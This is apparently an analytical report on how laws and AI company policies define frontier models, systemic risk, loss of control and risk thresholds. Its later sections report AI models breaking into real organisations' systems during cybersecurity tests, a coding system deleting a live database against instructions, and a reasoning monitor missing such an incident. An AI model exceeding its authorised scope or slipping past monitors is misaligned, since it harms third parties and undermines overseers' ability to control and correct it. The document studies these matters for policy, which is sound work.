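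News reports described the new bill inconsistently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that obligations would depend on "what a system can do", and then described frontier models as the largest and most capable systems. If the bill kept the draft's compute threshold, it would cover case C and leave out case A, the opposite of what a reader would expect from Saxena's first description.

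Although the original bill used the type of system to determine which companies had regular duties, it used a predicted outcome to determine when the government could stop them. WLRN reported that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" makes this test hard to meet. A laboratory that had just finished training case B might have created a serious risk, but if nobody outside the laboratory had access to the model, its lawyers could argue that no catastrophe was close.

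Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The other two bills appeared in the first days of December. They differ from it, and from each other, in the kind of fact that would allow the government to act:

| Bill | What the main rules apply to | What the government's decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Frontier models and the companies that train them | An imminent catastrophic risk |
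| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced AI models | Approval before every release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Frontier models | Government safety standards, and whether a release seems unacceptably dangerous |

Of the three, the MONITOR Act relies most on its system type. Any model in the class would need a licence, whether or not anyone suspected it of being dangerous, so a developer's first concern would be whether its model counted as "advanced". If that depended on compute, a mediocre model like case C would have to wait for approval, while case A could be sold without a licence.

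The SAFE AI Act gives more weight to testing. Government evaluators inside the companies would examine models before the companies deployed them, even internally. That would help with a model that was unexpectedly capable for its size, but only if the model was already in the class the bill covers. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability depends on an outcome, which a court can establish afterwards without deciding how capable the model was.

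The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. The two kinds of limit could give very different results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The ten-point gain would have counted towards a limit on capability growth, but almost no change would have counted towards a limit on improvement in pretraining. The index depends on which tests Anthropic included, so a regulator that limited capability growth would first have to choose a scale.

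A law can define frontier models broadly and still be weak. Anthropic's draft bill had a compute threshold ten times lower than California's, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Developers can accept a definition that covers more of their models if the law requires little of them.

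California Governor Gavin Newsom's government has recommended legal authority to cap the computing power that a company can devote to having AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The recommendation is not yet law. SB 53 counts the operations used to train one model, whereas this cap would apply to the computing power a company uses to run existing models for AI research. A laboratory could reach the cap by running thousands of copies of case A as researchers, without having trained a frontier model.

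## General-purpose models and systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. A general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable, but the company can try to rebut that presumption. Under California's law, a developer can't dispute that a foundation model above the state's threshold is a frontier model.

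The EU AI Act has a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The provider of such a model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines systemic risk through a model's capabilities, and presumes a model has those capabilities if it was trained with enough compute. Despite what the name suggests, a model can therefore be in this class without anyone having examined it and found a danger to society.

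### From the name to the number

Article 3 of the Act defines the main terms, and Article 51 determines which general-purpose models are classed as having systemic risk. The table follows the wording of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act.

| Term | Definition | What it refers to |
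|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | Displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different systems | A system type, marked off by breadth of capability |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Has high-impact capabilities, or equivalent capabilities or impact in the Commission's judgement | A system type, named after a possible outcome |
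| Systemic risk | A risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society, and can spread at scale | A possible outcome, limited to one kind of cause |
| High-impact capabilities | Capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models | A capability, measured against other models |
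| The presumption | More than 10^25 training operations | A proxy |

A model that equals the best models has "high-impact capabilities" even if nobody has used it yet, because the definition doesn't mention impact. The Act's general definition of risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). By that definition, good safeguards make a model less risky. But the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model, so "risk" in "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" means something closer to what the model could do without them.

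Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must then consider criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*. Under the same annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

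A model can belong to the class without reaching the threshold. One trained with 9×10^24 operations that equalled the world's best would have high-impact capabilities by definition and would belong immediately. But the Commission might have to discover the model itself because, according to the guidelines, providers must notify the Commission only on the basis of compute until it adopts other benchmarks.

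The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the classification procedure, the annex or any of the definitions in the table.

### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

The Commission's guidelines use an "indicative criterion" to identify general-purpose models. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text. The Commission used this criterion because it concluded that it could not feasibly list the tasks a general-purpose model must perform.

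This number is based on a remark in the Act that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, training a billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations (6 × 10^9 × 1.7×10^13). The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure because academic and non-profit groups had trained several of the smaller models among its original examples only for research.

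The definition takes precedence when it and the criterion give different results. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. It generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold amount of compute, but it isn't general-purpose because its task is too narrow. A smaller model that was competent at a wide range of tasks would qualify as an exception. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, because officials can rely on the number in easy cases and look at capability in hard ones. However, "a wide range" has no exact boundary, and the guidelines don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

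### Whether the definitions are circular

There is a good case that these definitions are circular. A model presents systemic risk because it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. According to Recital 111, "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with such capabilities should count as presenting those risks. The definitions therefore treat the most advanced models as a danger to society without explaining why.

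The comparison with "the most advanced models" is also circular, on a smaller scale. The European Commission treats having high-impact capabilities as equivalent to being among the most advanced models, so a model is among the most advanced if it matches the most advanced. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a test. The definition is satisfied if only the top model counts as most advanced, because no other model matches it. It is also satisfied if the top three count, because every model that scores at least 70 is already in the group, or if all five count. The definition requires the group to include every model at or above some cutoff, but it doesn't set the cutoff.

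The best reply is that the definitions are layered rather than circular. They end in facts that people can establish without knowing what "systemic risk" means, such as test scores and numbers of operations. The term also has a meaning of its own, since the risk must significantly affect the market and be able to spread. Providers need that meaning after classification, when they have to work out which risks to assess.

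Two of the Act's procedures also make sense only if capability does not determine risk. The provider of a highly capable model may argue that the model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model because of its impact. Under Article 3, the ordinary faults of a mediocre but very popular chatbot are not systemic risks, because they aren't specific to high-impact capabilities. Yet Recital 111 treats reach as a separate reason for classification, so the Commission could try to designate the chatbot anyway.

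The layered reading is logically more accurate, but the circular reading captures part of how the law works. The Act uses a definition to settle the factual question of whether advanced models endanger society, so officials don't have to prove it for each model. This is defensible as a precaution, since a regulator who waited for proof might act too late, but it makes the label weak evidence of danger. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A journalist who finds a model on the list can usually infer that it is advanced or took a lot of compute to train, but not that officials have found it dangerous.

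### Leaving the class without changing

As with the comparative meaning of "frontier model", a model can stop meeting this definition without changing. The Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time.

Suppose that in 2026 the weakest model in the class can materially help a novice with part of a biological attack. By 2029 it can still give the same help, but many newer models are far ahead of it, so it is no longer among the most advanced. Dropping it from the class is reasonable if the newer models give that help too, because the old one then adds little danger. But the newer models may refuse, while anyone can download the old one and remove its safeguards. An attacker would then prefer the model that had left the class. A relative definition is much better suited to watching for abilities nobody has seen before than to preventing a particular harm.

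The Act's procedure makes it harder for a model to leave the systemic-risk class than the definition implies. The threshold for the presumption stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, and a model's training compute never falls. A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. But Article 52 gives an express right to later reassessment only if the Commission designated the model, not if the model entered the class through compute and then fell behind the most advanced models.

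The Commission could exempt many ageing models at once by raising the threshold, and it must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. However, the Act lists better algorithms as one reason for an adjustment, and they are a reason to lower the threshold. The Commission therefore faces the same conflict as California's officials in their annual review.

The definition also leaves unclear which models form the comparison group. It refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models but does not specify that those models must be on sale. If a laboratory kept a far stronger model for its own staff and published the test results, a provider could argue that no public model matched the most advanced one.

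### Contesting a classification

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their use of compute in advance, so the duty can arise before training begins. The notification must include an estimate of the compute to two significant figures. The provider can attach arguments against classification, either that the model lacks the capabilities or that it has them but presents no systemic risk.

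To show that its model lacks these capabilities, a provider has to compare it with the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for actual or forecast test results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, training methods and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so this is easier for a provider whose model was trained with 1.1×10^25 operations than for one whose model was trained with 10^26.

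Showing that the risk is absent is probably harder. The provider has to point to the model's "specific characteristics", and the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. This rule is understandable, because users can get round safeguards and providers can switch them off. But the line between a safeguard and a characteristic isn't always clear. Suppose a developer removes all virology papers from the training data, and the finished model can provide almost no accurate information about viruses. The developer could describe this as a characteristic of the model, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation.

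Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first shows the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond. A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons for the request.

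The Commission can also carry out its own evaluations to enforce the Act. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, it can request access to a model's weights and require the provider to disable any logging that would track the evaluators. The Commission's evaluations matter because a company could make its model appear less capable by choosing weak prompts for its own tests.

### Systemic risk in the code of practice and in finance

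The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific about the dangers. Companies that sign it agree to assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

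Providers also have to look for other systemic risks. None of the four risks depends on how a model ranks against others, but once a model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, its provider no longer has a legal duty to assess them.

The code is voluntary. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a binding act, and according to its recitals, following a code does not create a presumption of compliance. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

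Financial regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before the AI Act, and they mean something different by it. The 2010 EU regulation that created the European Systemic Risk Board defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The system here is the network of banks, markets and payments. When a large bank fails, its creditors lose money and may sell assets to raise cash, which lowers prices and weakens other banks. International regulators therefore score the largest banks on their size, connections, complexity and cross-border business, and on how easily others could replace them. A bank can be systemically important without being well run or especially skilled, because so many others depend on it.

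The AI Act includes part of this idea when it refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but the two meanings still classify some risks differently. If a terrorist used an advanced model to cause an epidemic, the harm would fit the Act's definition even if no failure spread from one AI company to another. If thousands of lenders relied on one cheap model and an update made it reject sound loan applications, a banking regulator would recognise the problem of many firms depending on a single supplier. But the Act's definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a mediocre model could easily cause this one. Of the annex's criteria, the number of business users comes closest to the financial meaning.

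Thresholds have failed in finance too. In 2018 the US Congress raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $210 billion in assets, when it failed in March 2023, yet the authorities invoked a "systemic risk exception" to protect its depositors.

### Agents and products built on several models

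The Act's systemic-risk class covers only models, and AI systems are regulated separately. An agent, which uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with some independence, is usually a system. It might be able to break into a company's network even if its underlying model is harmless when used only for chat.

The Act partly deals with this. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. According to the Act's recitals, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider that builds its own model into its own product keeps its duties for the model, so it can't avoid them by selling only the finished agent.

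The same rule is less effective when another company builds the product. A start-up might connect three models from different providers, each trained with 6×10^24 operations, so that one plans, another writes code and the third operates a computer. Their combined training compute is 1.8×10^25 operations, but the Act counts each model separately, so its presumption of systemic risk applies to none of them. Together the models may be able to do things that none can do alone, yet nobody has a clear duty to assess the systemic risk of the combination. The start-up could become a model provider by retraining one of the models, but the Commission's indicative threshold for this is using more than a third of the original compute. Otherwise, only the rules for systems apply to the start-up. The strictest of these depend on a system's intended use, such as screening job applicants, rather than on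 whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A national authority generally still supervises a product like the start-up's, while the Commission supervises the providers of the three models, so no single regulator is responsible for the whole product.

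The omnibus also introduced the phrase "Agentic AI" into the Act, in a list of codes that describe what testing bodies are qualified to assess. The phrase appears under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", although many agents are based on general-purpose models, and systems based on those models have their own code. The list doesn't define an agent or create any duties for companies that build one.

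### The three cases under the Act

| System | General-purpose model? | High-impact capabilities presumed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: matches professionals at most computer-based work, 4×10^25 operations | Yes | Yes, at 4 times the threshold | In the class |
| Case B: biology model that could help cause an epidemic, 10^24 operations | No | The question doesn't arise | Outside the class |
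| Case C: ordinary abilities for its year, 2×10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, at 20 times the threshold | In the class unless its provider contests successfully |

Case A falls outside California's definition but inside the EU's. Its provider could avoid the EU classification only by showing that other models are much more capable, because the safeguards on its release don't count. Distilling it into a smaller model might not change the classification either, because the European Commission treats whatever a provider develops from its original large training run as the same model. California's SB 53 does not mention distillation.

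The EU's procedure can also separate case A from case C, which a compute threshold alone cannot do. The provider in case C could submit test results showing that its model is unremarkable, although the Commission would also consider that the compute was 20 times the threshold. The company might not want to submit detailed evidence that its most expensive product is mediocre. It might prefer to accept the duties and let customers infer from the list that the model is highly capable.

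Case B is not a general-purpose model, so the question of systemic risk doesn't arise. It was trained with more than 10^23 operations, but it doesn't generate language and its tasks are narrow. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a similar model out of scope, one trained with 10^24 operations only to simulate weather or other physical systems. Case B would still be too narrow if it printed its results as text. The Act may not apply to it at all if the developer made it solely for scientific research, because Article 2 exempts such models.

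The gap is hard to justify by the size of the harm. An epidemic would damage public health across the EU, and the code of practice requires companies to assess the risk that their models could help with biological attacks. A general model that gave less effective help than case B could still be in the class. The gap probably exists because legislators wrote this part of the Act for models that thousands of other companies build on, and generality describes those models well. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it can't close the gap by designating case B. Changing the compute threshold or the annex wouldn't remove that requirement. The EU would have to amend the Act or regulate biological models under a separate law.

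## Loss of control and dangerous-capability thresholds

The EU's code of practice lists loss of human control over a model as one of four systemic risks, alongside biological attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. The code's definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A chatbot that ignores one instruction in fifty could meet this definition because nobody can reliably direct it, but a reader who sees loss of control listed beside such attacks will probably picture a disaster instead.

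Terms like "frontier model" describe an ability or a class of models and come to suggest danger. The shift runs the other way with "loss of control", which describes a danger that people then identify with things they can observe or test today. The "risk levels" in AI companies' safety policies are also named for danger, but they are often the results of capability tests.

### Four meanings of "loss of control"

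Writers use the phrase in at least four ways:

| Meaning | What it refers to | How someone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A system breaks a rule or an instruction | Read the records of what it did |
| Capability | A system could evade oversight, whether or not it ever does | Test it |
| Event | Operators try to stop or correct a system and cannot | Investigate the incident |
| Lasting outcome | People cannot regain authority over AI systems, or only at enormous cost | Forecast it, or wait |

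Any of these can occur without the others. A coding assistant might delete a customer's files after the customer told it not to, then shut down normally when asked. Case A might be able to disable its monitoring software but never do so. Factory workers might be unable to stop a machine because somebody had cut the cable to the off switch, even though the software was following its instructions. People could also lose authority permanently without ever trying to stop a system, if they gradually came to depend on AI for decisions they no longer understood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "passive" loss of control and distinguishes it from "active" loss, in which AI systems undermine oversight.

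An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The paper notes that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails technically counts as loss of control, while the older literature on AI safety mostly treated it as a single threshold beyond which the risk was existential. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, instead uses warning levels from 0 to 5. Under its definition, which combines a behaviour with an event, the system must depart from its authorised constraints so far that the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state.

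### The Safety Report, Apollo Research and California

The 2026 Safety Report uses "loss of control" for a lasting outcome. In its scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording clearly includes cases where people could regain control at extreme cost, which the old wording left in doubt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new wording partly for that reason, and plans different responses for the extremely costly cases and the impossible ones. Neither 2026 document quantifies "extremely costly".

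The Safety Report also separates this outcome from its causes. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 it judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but not at the level needed. The report is otherwise careful, but its table of relevant capabilities defines two of them, deception and oversight evasion, as behaviours. A model that could deceive its developer but never did would therefore have the capability according to the table's heading but not according to the definition.

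Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, looked for a common definition of loss of control and didn't find one. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that the EU's definition arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition excludes this incident because the company easily regained control. They worry that without a clear definition, people will "cry wolf" over minor incidents and the public will start to dismiss the serious threat.

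Their solution is to divide loss of control into degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and the damage stays below about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from an American government threshold for national-level events.
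- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

"Deviation" is a useful word because it lets an engineer report a small failure without implying a catastrophe. The evidence for the scale is weaker. Stix and colleagues couldn't estimate the economic cost of persistence separately, so they used the same economic estimate for both measures. Their graph therefore can't show a scenario that is persistent but mild, such as a program that does almost no damage but that nobody can remove from the internet. They also left human disempowerment out of scope. If humanity survived but never regained its authority, that would clearly be loss of control under the Safety Report, but it has no obvious place among the three degrees.

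California's SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, requires developers to report "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" but does not define "loss of control". The phrase seems to describe an event, and the injury requirement excludes most rule-breaking. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if a model locked its operators out of a data centre for a week without deceiving or injuring anyone, unless the damage was large enough to meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

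Some summaries of California's SB 53 differ from the statute on when a loss of control must be reported. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists "loss of control" as reportable without mentioning injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes loss of control that causes injury or major property damage. The statute's item on loss of control mentions only death or bodily injury, as does the California State Assembly committee's analysis. A company that relied on Wharton's version might report every case in which a chatbot disobeyed instructions, even if no one was hurt.

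### The seven alternatives in S. 2938

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a system to have all three listed characteristics before it counts as a superintelligence, but a "loss-of-control scenario" needs only one of seven. According to the U.S. Senate text, it is a scenario in which an AI system does any of these things:

1. behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
2. deviates from rules that its designers or operators established
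3. alters operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
4. operates beyond the scope that its designers or operators intended
5. pursues goals different from the intended ones
6. subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
7. otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Only the last item mentions harm, and none requires that the operators be unable to stop the system. If a bank tells its customer-service chatbot to answer in English and it answers one customer in Spanish, the chatbot has deviated from a rule that its operator established. That makes it a loss-of-control scenario under this definition, as is an AI system taking over the world's armies. The phrase about humanity is grammatically part of the last item alone, though a lawyer could argue that the word "otherwise" shows that the drafters had harmful conduct in mind throughout.

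The breadth matters because the bill's testing programme would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss-of-control scenario and even an attempt at one. If a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking one of its rules in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 100,000 conversations is more than 99.99 percent. An official could truthfully tell Congress that a loss-of-control scenario was almost certain, and a senator could easily take this as a forecast of catastrophe.

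Supporters of the bill have read the term in the alarming sense. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, praises the bill for targeting the failures "most likely to produce civilizational catastrophe". That description fits a system that resists shutdown, but not the bank's chatbot.

There is a reasonable case for collecting data on small failures. Nobody can gather statistics on global disasters, and minor rule-breaking may be an early sign of something worse. As with the bill's definition of superintelligence, no penalty depends on the term, so defining it too broadly does little harm as long as officials report the seven kinds separately. A combined total would be meaningless and might count some incidents twice, because attempts to subvert oversight also appear under "scheming behavior",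 another kind of adverse incident.

The definition is broad, but it leaves out passive loss of control. If AI systems obeyed every instruction while people slowly forgot how to run their power grids and courts without AI, none of the seven things the definition lists would have happened.

### Testing the meanings on real incidents

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines what the models did and why. Whether Anthropic had lost control of them depends on how "loss of control" is defined.

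If loss of control is defined as a behaviour, the incidents mostly qualify. The models took harmful actions that nobody had authorised, and Anthropic concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It is less clear that they broke an explicit rule, because none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The models also never pursued anything beyond their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. The incidents would still qualify under S. 2938, because attacking real companies was plainly beyond the scope the operators intended.

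The incidents provide only indirect evidence of a capability to evade oversight, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade it. When Anthropic later checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors reliably detected this kind of behaviour. A second type of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. A model can therefore get past a particular safeguard without trying to hide, so a claim that it "can evade oversight" needs to specify the type of oversight.

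The hardest question is whether there was a loss-of-control event. No one tried and failed to stop the models. But each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic discovered the runs only later, by searching its records; an incident from January came to light in August. It seems more accurate to call this a failure of supervision, since the operators could have ended the runs at any time had they been watching. One could still argue that operators who don't know what a system is doing can't prevent the harm, which would satisfy part of the Institute for Security and Technology's definition.

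The incidents clearly had no lasting outcome, since the runs ended and Anthropic went on to study and retest the models. On Apollo's scale, the incidents were probably deviations, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests damage near $1.4 billion. They would probably not be critical safety incidents under SB 53 either, because the account mentions no deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no concealment.

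Press coverage used stronger language. TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue", which implies that they had their own aims, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task. The headline of IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* described a separate incident at OpenAI as a loss-of-control scare. A model in training had gained limited internet access, and in response OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days. OpenAI could still stop its models, so in that sense it kept control.

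Dismissing the incidents because nothing permanent happened would be just as wrong. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, but in September it withdrew that explanation and called the behaviour misaligned. The revised account is still a company's assessment of its own models, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

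AI companies' safety policies are similarly ambiguous about risk. Most set thresholds at which a company has to add safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold specifies how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

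A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. Case B, the biology model, could materially help someone cause an epidemic, so it would cross a capability threshold for biological weapons whether its developer guarded or released it. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic caused with its help is 1 in 100,000 if the model stays on a guarded computer and 1 in 100 if anyone can download it. Under a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, the guarded model would be acceptable and the downloadable one would not. These numbers are invented, and the main objection to risk thresholds is that real ones are hard to find.

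Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities. They found that in 2024 companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a large harm, and gave less attention to how likely that harm was.

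### What the companies' policies measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of July 2026, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds:

| Threshold | What crosses it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training | A capability |
| New chemical or biological weapons | AI that could replace the scarce experts whom such a project needs | A capability |
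| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily and give extensive access, and that has moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | A use and a capability |
| Automated research | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | A capability or an outcome |

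The policy calls the last of these a "capability threshold", although a doubling in the pace of progress is a change in the world, and one that is hard to measure. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that its November model had not crossed the research threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by 3. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, and Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. Zvi and Anthropic may therefore be measuring different things.

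Elsewhere the policy refers to deciding whether "risk thresholds" have been passed, apparently a reference to the same table. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as existential threats, and says it has not adopted SB 53's definition.

An OpenAI announcement from April 2025 describes two capability levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. Both levels define abilities by the harm they might lead to. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI assesses the likelihood of harm separately, after taking its safeguards into account. A model that reaches High can go on sale once OpenAI judges that the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's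 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it had added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before each stage of a model's use, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework relied on capability thresholds, according to Koessler and colleagues. By 2025, Stix and colleagues note, the company had committed to assessing abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". The phrase describes an outcome, but the assessment concerns what the model can do.

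### When "high risk" reports a test result

OpenAI's original 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues point out in a footnote. A model only had to perform well enough on tests of a dangerous skill to reach one, but a journalist who read that a model had reached a high risk threshold could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI expected it to cause harm.

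The announcements about Astra in August 2026 could be misread in the same way. OpenAI reported that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the model, which it had not yet released. This is a weaker claim than a finding that the model has those capabilities, and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly described the finding as preliminary, but it also explained that OpenAI delays or adds safeguards to any model that poses an "unacceptable level of risk". A hurried reader could combine the two statements and conclude that OpenAI had found Astra unacceptably dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made a similar connection by presenting the preliminary result as evidence of growing risks.

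AI systems with the same underlying capabilities can pose different risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers have direct access to Mythos. A test of the underlying model gives the same result for both, but the risk each poses depends on its safeguards and who uses it.

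The same document uses "low" risk to mean both that a model can't do something and that it probably won't. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low because the model was much less able than its human researchers. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins made it less certain how its models would behave.

Judging the risk from misalignment requires much more than a capability test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm. A reader could accept the test results but reject the conclusion because they doubt the claim about safeguards.

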